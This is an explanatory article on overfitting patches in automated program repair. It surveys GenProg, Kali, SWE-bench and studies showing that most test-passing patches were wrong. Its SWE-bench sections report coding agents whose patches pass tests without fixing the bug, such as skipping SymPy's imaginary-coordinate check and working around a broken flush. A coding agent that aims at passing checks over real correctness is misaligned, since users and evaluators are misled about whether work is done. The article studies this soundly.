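# Plausible but incorrect patches: program repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

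## What is a patch that passes the tests but is wrong?

Automated program repair is the use of software tools to fix faults in programs without a person writing the fix. A repair tool edits the faulty program's source code, and the edit is called a patch. In most of this research, a patch is judged by whether it passes the program's tests. But a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. It may leave the fault in place for inputs the tests don't cover, or break a feature they don't check. Researchers reported cases as early as 2009 and have studied such patches systematically since 2015. At first they studied patches from tools that rearranged a program's existing statements, and lately they have studied patches from coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands.

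A defect, or bug, is a fault in the code that makes a program behave differently from how its developers intended. A test runs the program, or one function of it, on a particular input and checks the result. A test suite is the set of tests a project keeps and reruns when the code changes. An oracle is whatever determines whether a result is right, such as the expected value in a test, a formal specification, or a person reading the output. A suite has a finite number of tests, while most programs accept an unlimited number of inputs, so a suite is always an incomplete specification, as Zhang, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023). Repair tools mostly treat the suite as the specification anyway, because few projects have anything more formal.

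### The generate-and-validate loop

Generate-and-validate repair means producing many candidate patches and keeping those that pass the tests. The standard example is GenProg, a tool that Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* in 2009. They explain it on a C program of about a dozen lines that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever, because no statement stops it after the printing. GenProg goes about the repair like this:

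1. The user supplies the tests. One of them fails and exhibits the defect: on 0 and 55, the program should print 55 and stop. The others already pass and stand for behaviour worth keeping: on 1071 and 1029, it should print 21.
2. GenProg runs the tests and logs which statements each one executes. Statements that only the failing test reaches are the prime suspects. Those that passing tests also reach get a much smaller chance of being edited, and GenProg never edits code that the failing test does not touch.
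3. It generates candidates by deleting a suspect statement, inserting another one after it, or swapping the two. The inserted code always comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it properly in another. GenProg also splices pairs of candidates together.
4. It compiles each candidate, runs the tests and computes a score. In the published experiments a candidate earned one point for each originally passing test that it still passed, and ten for passing the test that used to fail.
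5. High-scoring candidates become the parents of the next round. The search ends when a candidate passes every test, or when it runs out of rounds (ten, with 40 candidates in each).
6. GenProg then discards every edit that it can drop without failing a test. What remains is the patch.

For the divisor program, the only change that remains is an `exit(0)`, copied from the program's last line to just after the early print statement. This is the right fix. With just the two tests above, the faulty program scores 1 and the fixed one scores 11. But a candidate that deletes the whole algorithm, prints the second number and exits scores 10, almost as much as the correct fix, because it handles 0 and 55 correctly. Only the test on 1071 and 1029 keeps GenProg from accepting it.

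Weimer and colleagues ran GenProg on ten C programs, each with one failing test and two to six passing ones, and saw that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong. One program was a small web server with a security hole in how it handled POST requests, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form. When the researchers left out the one test that sent an ordinary POST request, GenProg closed the hole by making the server refuse all POST requests. They thought this was tolerable as a quick fix, and observed that adding the missing test produces a better patch.

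### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

The early papers had no term for a patch that passed the tests but was wrong. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), the fuller account of the tool of the same name, defined a repair as a set of changes that makes a program pass a set of tests, so any patch that passed counted as a repair. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) distinguished passing the tests from being correct. It re-examined GenProg's reported repairs and found that most of them were wrong.

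The vocabulary has been fairly stable since. A plausible patch passes every test used to validate it. A correct patch repairs the defect for all legitimate inputs and breaks nothing else. An overfitting patch is plausible but incorrect because it fits the tests rather than the intended behaviour. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can match its training data closely but do badly on new data.

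A real overfitting patch, small enough to check by hand, comes from Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory C course. One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. Here is one student's attempt, put into Python with shorter variable names:

```python
def median(a, b, c):
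    if a == b or a == c or b < a < c or c < a < b:
        return a
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
        return b
    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

The student forgot one ordering. When `b` is the smallest number and `a` the largest, the median is `c`, but no condition matches and the function ends without returning a proper answer. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg six tests for this program, and three of them are enough to follow what happened:

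| Test | Expected | Student's version | GenProg's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median(0, 0, 1)` | 0 | passes | passes |
| `median(2, 0, 1)` | 1 | fails | passes |
| `median(0, 2, 3)` | 2 | passes | passes |

In one run GenProg produced this:

```python
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:
        return a
    if b < a:
        return c
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:
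        return b
    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

The patch passes all three tests, and the other three as well. But it fails on the input 6, 2 and 8, whose median is 6. The student's faulty program correctly returned 6, while the patched program returns 8 because 2 is less than 6.

The new rule, "if `b` is less than `a`, return `c`", is right for one of the three possible orderings in which `b` is less than `a`. Only one of the six tests has a second number smaller than the first, and it happens to have that ordering. Smith and colleagues had seven separate tests, written by the course instructor, which GenProg could not use. The student's program passes six of those seven, and the "repaired" program passes five.

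With a different random seed, GenProg found another patch for the same program. This patch leaves the student's conditions unchanged and returns `c` when none of them holds. In that case only `c` can be the median, so the patch is correct. The equality checks are harmless because if two of the three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. Both patches pass all six tests GenProg had, even though the first patch makes the program worse.

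The review article *Automated Program Repair* (2019) gives an extreme example of overfitting in a patch for a function that classifies triangles. The patch is a list of `if` statements, each of which checks for the exact input of one test and returns the expected answer. It would pass the whole suite but be useless on any other triangle.

### Four possible outcomes

A patch is correct or wrong, and the tests accept it or reject it, which makes four combinations.

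| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct patch** | Right verdict | False negative |
| **Wrong patch** | False positive (an overfitting patch) | Right verdict |

The median patch that returns 8 for 6, 2 and 8 is a false positive. False negatives get less attention, but they matter just as much to anyone who counts passes. They occur when a test checks for something that a correct patch doesn't need to do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes the cleanup of a set of coding tasks, gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had reported that one function accepted an argument called `copy` and then ignored it. The developers decided to retire the argument, and their test checks for a deprecation warning with specific wording that they had agreed on in a discussion not included in the bug report. A patch that made the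 argument work would fail that test, as would one that added a deprecation warning with different wording.

Under some definitions in the literature, a correct patch can never fail the tests. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct when it passes the tests and behaves the same as the developer patch, the fix that the project's developers merged. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on assessing patches automatically, uses nearly the same wording. This definition did little harm with tools like GenProg, which discard every candidate that fails, so nobody examines the correct patches that a bad test rejected. It works less well for scoring a coding agent, where a failed test counts against the agent whether or not the test was fair.

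### Coding agents and the tests they do not see

GenProg needs a failing test before it can begin. A language-model coding agent instead gets the project's repository and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request in ordinary prose, and it has to work out from the issue what the program should do. It can change any file and write new code, while GenProg could only delete statements or move them around. The agent usually does not see the tests used to score its patch, though it can run the repository's existing tests and write its own.

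GenProg searches until it finds a patch that passes the tests, so any patch it returns will pass them. A pass is better evidence of correctness when an agent submits one patch without having seen the tests, because the agent could not have tailored the patch to them. Even then, it is evidence only about the behaviour that the tests check. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore still use the older term "plausible" for an agent's passing patch.

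Most of the evidence about agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying each developer patch, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the developer patch, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developer patch adds or removes about 33 lines.

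To score a patch, the benchmark's software restores the repository to its state before the developers' fix, installs it, adds the developers' updated tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent gets credit only if every test on two lists passes. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix, check that nothing else broke. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply to the code.

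The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks whether the issue is resolved. Wang and colleagues point out that the software runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so the pass-to-pass list leaves out the rest of the project's tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 together with the creators of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault in the issue text or the tests. OpenAI asked the developers whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that accepted wrong patches only in a free-text box for other problems.

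*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, some of which are private start-up code. The developers' patches average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each task description, added a list of requirements and supplied any function or class names the tests depend on. They also reviewed the fail-to-pass tests and removed those that were irrelevant or too broad. Scoring works as in SWE-bench.

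Wang and colleagues describe a false positive on Verified. A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, had switched off automatic simplification and tried to create the point (1, 2), but got an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. With simplification off, the check for imaginary numbers wrongly flagged every input. The developers corrected the check. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped it whenever simplification was off. This removes the error and passes the benchmark's tests, but SymPy now accepts points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

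## How did researchers find that most test-passing patches were wrong?

GenProg's reputation rested largely on one experiment, in which Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each (*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*). The bugs came from eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, the web server lighttpd and the image library libtiff. Two later tools built on GenProg seemed to do about as well. RSRepair makes similar edits but chooses them at random instead of building on the best earlier candidates. Its developers tried it on 24 of the 55 bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed, and reported fixing all 24. AE tries the possible single edits in turn, skipping any it can tell are equivalent to one it has already tested. Its developers reported fixing 54 of the 105 bugs.

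Other researchers mostly took these numbers at face value. One group had programmers do maintenance work on code that GenProg had patched, and found that they did it as accurately as on code with human-written patches and with less effort. Qi and colleagues at MIT looked for a systematic check of whether the patches were correct and found none, so they did their own, which was possible because the patches, the faulty programs and the tests were all public. They also asked repeatedly for the patches of another prominent tool, PAR, but never got them.

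### Most of the patches failed their own tests

GenProg keeps only patches that pass the tests, so all the published ones should at least have been plausible. Qi and colleagues checked this by applying each patch, recompiling the program, running it on the test inputs and comparing the output with the correct output.

GenProg's developers had run it ten times on each defect and collected 414 patches. Only 110 gave the right output on every test input. The other 304 failed at least one of the tests that were supposed to have validated them. For 37 of the 55 defects reported as repaired, none of the patches was plausible.

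The fault lay in the software that ran the tests. GenProg starts a test harness, which GenProg's developers wrote for each program. The harness starts a test script, which usually came from the program's own developers, and the script runs the patched program on a test input. GenProg doesn't compare outputs itself and relies only on whether the harness reports success. If the script or the harness checks the wrong thing, GenProg will accept patches that fail.

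Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops. Zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong, so a patched libtiff tool could write a garbled image, stop normally, and still pass. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy, meaning that it checks a property that often goes along with correct output, but not the output itself. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg produced, 137 were implausible.

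PHP's problem was stranger. PHP is a programming language, and the program under repair was its interpreter, which reads PHP code and runs it. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP too, so something had to interpret the script. The harness used the patched interpreter:

1. GenProg compiles a candidate version of the interpreter.
2. The harness uses this candidate to run the test script.
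3. The test script starts the candidate again, this time on the test itself, and is supposed to exit with zero only if the test passes.
4. The harness accepts the patch if it sees an exit code of zero.

A bad patch could therefore pass by making the test script stop early with an exit code of zero. The harness also accepted some crashes, because it kept only the exit code from the status number and discarded the part where the operating system records a crash. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) give an extreme case in the slides for their conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*. One accepted patch in effect made the PHP interpreter exit with zero as soon as it started, so it couldn't run any PHP, including the test script.

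GenProg's published results contain 196 patches for 28 PHP defects. Only 29 of the patches, for five defects, were plausible, so 167 were implausible. (The paper also gives this figure as 138, but 167 is the one that, added to libtiff's 137, matches the total of 304 implausible patches.) PHP and libtiff therefore account for all of GenProg's implausible patches.

RSRepair and AE used the same testing software and had the same problem. RSRepair's developers had published patches from 100 runs per defect, and Qi and colleagues examined the first five for each defect, 120 patches in all. Only five of the 75 patches for libtiff were plausible. Half of AE's 54 patches were plausible.

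There had been an earlier sign of this. The PAR group had tested a version of GenProg on 119 Java defects and got plausible patches for only 16, or 13%, compared with the 52% reported for C. Qi and colleagues suggest weak proxies as one explanation for the gap. Their corrected figure for C is 18 of 105 defects, or 17%, which is closer to the Java result. The comparison is loose, though, because GenProg works on C and the PAR group had to reimplement it for Java.

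### Few of the remaining patches were correct

Next, the MIT group read each plausible patch in the context of its program and judged that almost none of the patches repaired the defects.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
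| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plausible patches that only delete functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |

Even the correct patches were simple. All three tools succeeded on the same two defects, and each correct patch deleted an `if` statement. One deletion removed an obsolete check from PHP. The other removed Python's support for two-digit years, a working feature that the developers had decided to drop. By the MIT group's count, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes like this rather than bugs. AE's third correct patch was the only one that added code. AE copied an existing block of code to the right place, which fixed a PHP function that misread web addresses containing question marks.

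Qi and colleagues judged the patches themselves, and two of them, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing competing repair tools that they tried on the same 105 defects. But for each plausible patch they called wrong, they wrote a new test that the patch fails and the developers' own patch passes. Each patch they called correct behaves the same as the developers' patch. They concede that correctness can be hard to settle in general, or even to define, but say that it was clear for these defects. They also didn't pick hard cases, since GenProg's developers had assembled the benchmark. A separate audit of Java patches that year had a broadly similar result.

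A better reason for caution is that the three tools are similar. RSRepair and AE reuse GenProg's basic edits and testing software, so the study mostly examines one method rather than automated repair as a whole.

### What the wrong patches did

Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting a statement or block, or inserting a `return` or `exit` so that the program never reached the code after it. This wasn't always obvious from the text of a patch, which might contain several edits, but 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches had the same effect as a single deletion. These patches passed mainly because the failing test was often the only one that used the affected feature.

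One of the libtiff defects shows how harmful this can be. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a result that is too large wraps round to a smaller one, which is called integer overflow. An attacker can exploit this with a file whose sizes are chosen to make the program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. libtiff had a check against this, but the developers had coded it wrongly and it rejected something it should have allowed. The test suite tested for that mistake, but not for whether the check still rejected what it should. The generated patches removed the check, which made the test pass but brought back a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff, through which a remote attacker could run code of their choice.

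Other patches disabled ordinary features. One left the compression program gzip unable to decompress normal files. A few were arguably useful despite being wrong. They removed a check that stopped lighttpd from starting when its configuration file contained an unknown setting.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in the patches from the original GenProg experiments of 2009. Of 11 defects, GenProg had repaired only two correctly, both in demonstration programs of under 30 lines. Several of the other nine patches made the program nearly useless:

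- `uniq` removes repeated lines from a file. The patched version ignores the file and behaves as if it were empty. The tests checked only the exit code.
- `look` finds the lines that begin with a given string. One patch makes it exit without printing anything. It passed because the right output in every test was no output.
- `units` converts between units of measurement, and crashed if the user typed too much text. The patched version forgets all its units whenever it reads one it doesn't know, so every later conversion fails. Long input can still crash it.

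GenProg's developers had wondered why their tool could repair a defect with a simple change when the human fix was complicated. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches didn't repair the defects, which needed complicated fixes like the human ones. They also question the maintenance study, which gave no sign that any participant had noticed the patches were wrong.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

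If nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches were deletions, a tool that could do nothing else should perform about as well. The MIT group built one and called it Kali. It has three kinds of edit, which it tries in this order:

1. Force the condition of an `if` statement to be always true or always false, so that the program always takes the same branch.
2. Insert a `return`, so that the function stops at that point.
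3. Delete a statement, along with anything nested inside it.

Kali tries these on the 500 statements that look most suspicious. Qi and colleagues rank a statement higher if more failing tests execute it. They break ties in favor of statements that fewer passing tests execute, and then in favor of those that run later in the failing tests. Kali goes down the list in order, with no genetic search or randomness, until a patch passes every test.

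On the 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two, and AE had matched Kali's totals. Kali never had more than 1,700 candidates for a defect, while the other tools seem to have had tens of thousands. Kali usually found its patch within an hour. Unlike Kali, GenProg also needed a person to specify which source file to repair.

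The comparison of plausible patches is a little unfair to GenProg. Kali ran with corrected test scripts, while GenProg had stopped searching whenever a faulty script accepted a patch. With working scripts, it might have kept searching and found plausible patches for a few more defects. However, Kali's libtiff patches also had to pass an extra check. The corrected libtiff scripts still couldn't compare images completely, because parts of an image file can vary from run to run without being wrong, so the researchers inspected the outputs by hand and rejected seven of the 12 patches that had passed.

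Qi and colleagues used Kali as a baseline and didn't propose it for repairing software. If a tool that can only remove code produces as many plausible patches as a repair tool, then that count is a poor measure of the repair tool's ability to repair anything. They thought Kali could still help programmers find defects, since its incorrect patches were often in the right place. Of its 24 plausible but incorrect patches, 13 changed a line that the developers also changed, and another five changed the same function as the developers did.

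### GenProg with better tests

GenProg may have produced incorrect patches because the tests were bad, so Qi and colleagues checked whether it would find correct ones with better tests. They corrected the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts compare images, and added the new tests that exposed the wrong patches. Then they reran GenProg for every defect and random seed that had led to an incorrect patch.

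The first round produced 13 patches, for one defect in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. The researchers wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

They offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg could never have made the correct patches, because it can only delete code or copy statements already in the program. Long and Rinard's own tool, SPR, can also write new conditions, and it can generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg can generate correct patches for only three of those 20. Another group's study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers also supports this explanation, since only 3% to 17% of the changes could have been put together from lines already in the program.

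The other explanation is that GenProg searches badly. Genetic search can improve step by step when partly right candidates score higher than entirely wrong ones. But most of these defects had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passes the other tests, so a candidate can score higher only by passing that one. The score therefore doesn't show whether a candidate is getting closer, and the search becomes little better than guessing. RSRepair, which searches randomly, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer attempts.

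Both explanations may be true, but the first seems more basic, because a search can't find a patch that its edits can't produce. A richer set of edits did help. Qi and colleagues report in their slides that Prophet, a successor to SPR that ranks candidates by their resemblance to successful human patches, found correct patches for 15 of the 105 defects. But it found plausible patches for 42, so most of its test-passing patches were still wrong.

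In the reruns, the stronger tests got rid of GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to more correct ones. The MIT group's summary, that stronger tests don't help, is true only in that second respect. With the stronger tests, GenProg would repair two of the 105 defects, both correctly, and return nothing for the rest. For someone deciding whether to trust a patch, that is a large improvement on 55 reported repairs, of which 53 are wrong. However, the researchers wrote many of the extra tests after seeing the wrong patches, and an ordinary user would not have them.

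### Testing patches with tests the tool never saw

Smith and colleagues, whose study supplied the median example, instead used two test suites. They gave one to the repair tool, then measured its patches with a held-out suite that they had kept from the tool.

This needs programs with two good, independent test suites, which are hard to find, so the researchers used homework. The 998 faulty programs came from a class of about 200 students at the University of California, Davis, who had six small assignments, such as finding the smallest of four numbers or counting syllables. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission they learned how many tests they had passed but not what the tests were.

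For each assignment, the instructor wrote one test suite from the written description, by dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing one of each. The researchers made a second suite mainly by running KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise a program's different branches, on the instructor's solution. They added tests by hand where KLEE missed a branch. Each suite has six to ten tests.

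In the main experiment, the researchers gave the tools the instructor's tests and held out the KLEE tests. They ran each tool on the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. For each program, they used the full suite and random samples of about a quarter, a half and three quarters of it, 20 times at each size, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch at least once for 60% of the programs, and RSRepair (which the paper calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) did so for 57%.

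The median patch from both GenProg and RSRepair passed 75% of the held-out tests. The mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for RSRepair. These are percentages of tests passed, not of patches that were correct. But a patch that fails any valid test is wrong, and a median of 75% means that at least half the patches failed a quarter or more of the held-out tests, so at least half were wrong. AE, which the researchers tried more briefly, did worse, with a median of 50%.

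A program with little wrong with it also had more working behavior that a patch could break. Among programs that passed most of their tests before the repair, the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. This matters because mature software usually has one failing test and a great many passing ones.

Smith and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what affected the quality of the patches:

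- **More tests.** Patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tool had more of the instructor's suite to work with. The trend was clear but weak, and the full suite did not prevent overfitting.
- **Where the tests came from.** When the researchers swapped the suites, so that the tools worked with the KLEE tests and the instructor's tests were held out, the patches were much worse. This was the largest effect in the study. The median patch that returns 8 for 6, 2 and 8 came from this arrangement.
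- **Smaller patches.** GenProg's last step, which strips out unnecessary edits, made no detectable difference. Some researchers had expected it to reduce overfitting, on the theory that a small change has less room for special cases.
- **Voting.** Where GenProg or RSRepair had found at least three patches for a program, the researchers combined them into one program that runs them all and returns the most common answer. This helped slightly when the patches were poor and otherwise made no real difference, presumably because the patches tended to be wrong in the same ways.

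They also compared the tools with the students, using each student's final submission as the human fix. The students overfitted too, and many of their final programs failed held-out tests. The difference between them and the tools was not statistically significant. The comparison is fair in that both were working towards the same test suite, but the students were beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools compare with professional programmers.

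### How the two studies fit together

The studies have opposite strengths. Qi and colleagues studied real defects in large programs and judged whether each plausible patch was correct, but their sample was small and many of their findings came from broken test scripts. Smith and colleagues had hundreds of programs and could change one condition at a time, but the programs were tiny and nobody judged the patches individually. Their test suites were also so small that a single failure can move a patch's score by more than ten points.

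Smith and colleagues found that repair tools overfitted on student programs even when the tests compared actual outputs and covered the assignments well, so the problem in the MIT study was not just careless scripting. Their data also show that the exit code is a poor proxy for correctness. Of the 8,884 test failures they recorded across the faulty programs, 8,469, or 95%, were cases where the program gave the wrong output. A script that looked only for crashes and error codes would have missed nearly all of these.

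GenProg's creators don't seem to have published a direct rebuttal of the MIT study, and two of them gave it some help. Westley Weimer commented on a draft, and Claire Le Goues told the MIT group that the libtiff scripts came from libtiff's own developers. The benchmark's maintainers knew about the errors and were working on them by the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, but PHP's tests still ran on the patched interpreter and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

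*The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, published at the end of 2015 by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, is the closest thing to a reply. It expands the 105 defects to 185 and presents the student programs as a companion set. Le Goues and colleagues say they modified all the old defect scenarios and validated them more rigorously.

Le Goues also co-wrote the student-program study with three others, so one of GenProg's creators helped make the case against judging patches by the tests used to build them. That paper recommends that anyone evaluating a repair tool withhold some tests from it, including some that run the same code as the failing test.

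## Why do test suites accept wrong patches?

As the student programs showed, a test suite can work exactly as its developers intended and still accept wrong patches.

### Few inputs, and one fix in mind

A function that takes three 32-bit integers, such as the median function, has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, or about 8 × 10²⁸. GenProg had six tests for the median function. Programmers can manage with so few because a program usually applies the same rule to whole groups of inputs, so testing one input from a group gives some evidence about the others. Choosing those tests means guessing where one rule stops and another begins. A patch can move those boundaries or add new ones, so the old tests may no longer cover every group.

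Developers also write most tests for a narrower purpose than judging other people's patches. When they fix a bug, they add a test to check that their own fix works and keeps working. A benchmark like SWE-bench uses the same test to separate all correct patches from all wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) attributes many of the wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts to this mismatch.

One example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. But their test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 patches that leave out the conversion and still pass, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. It's debatable how much this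 matters, since the issue covered only the switch to the environment variable. The developers may have seen no need to test the conversion because their own code already included it.

### Code that no test runs, and results that no test checks

If the tests never run a piece of code, a patch can do anything there without failing a test. Programmers can find these gaps with a coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests run. Kali's deletions benefited from a milder version of this problem, since the failing test was often the only one that ran the deleted code.

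Coding agents can create new gaps in test coverage. The developers' tests may run every line of the developers' patch but miss a branch that only the agent's patch has. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) points out that SWE-bench doesn't check for this.

Other code runs during testing, but no assertion checks what it did. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, give an example of a list that counts how often it has changed. Here it is in Python:

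```python
class VersionedList:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []
        self.version = 0

    def add(self, item):
        self.items.append(item)
        self.increment_version()

    def increment_version(self):
        self.version += 1

def test_add():
    numbers = VersionedList()
    numbers.add(1)
    assert len(numbers.items) == 1
```

The test executes every line of the class, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But the test would still pass if `increment_version` did nothing. A method is called pseudo-tested if the tests run it but all still pass when you remove its body.

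Vera-Pérez and colleagues searched for pseudo-tested methods automatically. Their tool empties one method at a time, makes it return a fixed value such as 0 or an empty string if it has to return something, and reruns the tests. They analyzed more than 28,000 methods in 21 open-source Java projects and found pseudo-tested methods in every project. The search finds only the extreme cases and misses methods where the tests check some effects but not others. Developers from three of the projects looked through 101 of the pseudo-tested methods and thought that only 30 deserved more testing. So some of these gaps remain because developers don't think closing them is worth the effort.

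An assertion can also check the right result without checking what caused it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes another Django issue. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it, and "flushing" sends it immediately. Django wraps the output stream in its own object, and calling `flush` on that object did nothing. The developers' test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes more text, and then checks that the underlying stream was flushed at some point.

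One agent, using the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, made every write flush the stream but left `flush` broken. The patch passes the test because the two writes cause the flushes that the test checks for. It failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit `flush` call. The patch also crashes on output objects that can write but have no `flush` method, which worked before. Gao found that even with the correct fix, the test could pass without the explicit call, because Python flushed the stream anyway when it disposed of the wrapper.

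### Incomplete fixes and regressions

A wrong patch can leave some of the faulty behavior unrepaired or break behavior that was correct. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) defines these two problems by dividing a program's possible inputs into those it handled incorrectly before the repair and those it handled correctly.

- **Incomplete fixing** means that the patch repairs some of the wrongly handled inputs but not all of them.
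- **Regression introduction** means that the patch breaks at least one input that the program used to handle correctly.

An A-overfitting patch has only the first problem, a B-overfitting patch has only the second, and an AB-overfitting patch has both.

They illustrate this with a small function that should add 1 to every whole number from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from any other. The faulty version gets 5, 6 and 7 wrong. The correct condition for adding 1 is `0 < x < 8`, but a repair tool could settle on a different one depending on which inputs the tests use:

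| Condition in the patch | Inputs tested | Still wrong | Newly wrong | Kind of patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0 < x < 7` | 0, 1, 6, 8 | 7 | none | A-overfitting |
| `0 < x < 10` | 0, 1, 7, 10 | none | 8, 9 | B-overfitting |
| `-1 < x < 7` | −1, 1, 6, 8 | 7 | 0 | AB-overfitting |

The bad median patch is B-overfitting because it handles the ordering that the student forgot but breaks two that the student had right. Gao's flush patch is AB-overfitting because `flush` still doesn't work and some outputs that used to work now crash. In SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests are meant to catch incomplete fixes, and the pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch regressions.

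To see how common each problem is, Yu, Martinez and colleagues ran Nopol, a tool that repairs the conditions of `if` statements, on 224 real Java bugs. Nopol works out from the test runs what a condition must evaluate to, then solves for an expression that fits. It found plausible patches for 42 bugs. The researchers generated many extra tests and took the expected results from the developers' fixed versions. These tests exposed 26 of the patches as wrong: seven were A-overfitting, 13 were B-overfitting and six were AB-overfitting. The researchers then read the other 16 patches and judged 14 of them wrong too, so the extra tests had missed 14 of the 40 wrong patches.

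The division also shows why generating more tests isn't a complete solution. A test generator can easily produce inputs, but not the correct outputs for them, so it usually runs the current program and records the results as the expected answers. These tests can catch regressions on inputs the program already handles correctly, but on other inputs they require the patched program to keep producing the wrong output. When Yu, Martinez and colleagues added such tests to the tests Nopol used, discarding any that made a repair impossible, they reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them. Incomplete fixing lessened for two bugs and worsened for two.

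### Wrong patches far outnumber correct ones

In the small function above, tests on 7 and 10 allow three upper limits: `x < 8`, `x < 9` and `x < 10`. Only the first is correct. In a real program, a tool can try different variables, comparisons and places in the code, and many more combinations will happen to pass the tests.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the plausible patches that their own tools, SPR and Prophet, found for the 69 of GenProg's 105 defects that were real bugs. They gave each tool 16 different search spaces, or sets of patches it could generate, by varying how many statements it could edit and how complicated the new code could be. They let the tools run for up to 12 hours per defect and recorded every plausible patch instead of stopping at the first.

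None of the search spaces contained a correct patch for 45 of the 69 defects. For 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any defect was four. Plausible patches were much more common. With its standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the non-PHP defects, of which seven were correct, and 285 for the PHP defects, of which 18 were correct.

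Long and Rinard attribute this difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. For three PHP defects, the tests rejected every wrong patch the tools tried. PHP is only one program and may differ from the rest in other ways, but more tests should let fewer wrong patches pass. Even so, about 94% of Prophet's plausible patches for PHP were wrong.

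A repair tool normally returns the first patch that passes, so a wrong patch can block a correct one that comes later in the search. This creates a problem for anyone trying to improve a tool by letting it generate more kinds of patch. Here is what happened when Long and Rinard gave Prophet the largest search space:

| | Standard search space | Largest search space |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the search space | 19 | 24 |
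| Correct patch found first | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong patch found first | 4 | 11 |
| No plausible patch in 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer, partly because testing so many candidates took longer. Weak tests add to this time, since a tool can drop a bad patch at its first failed test but has to run the whole suite on one that passes.

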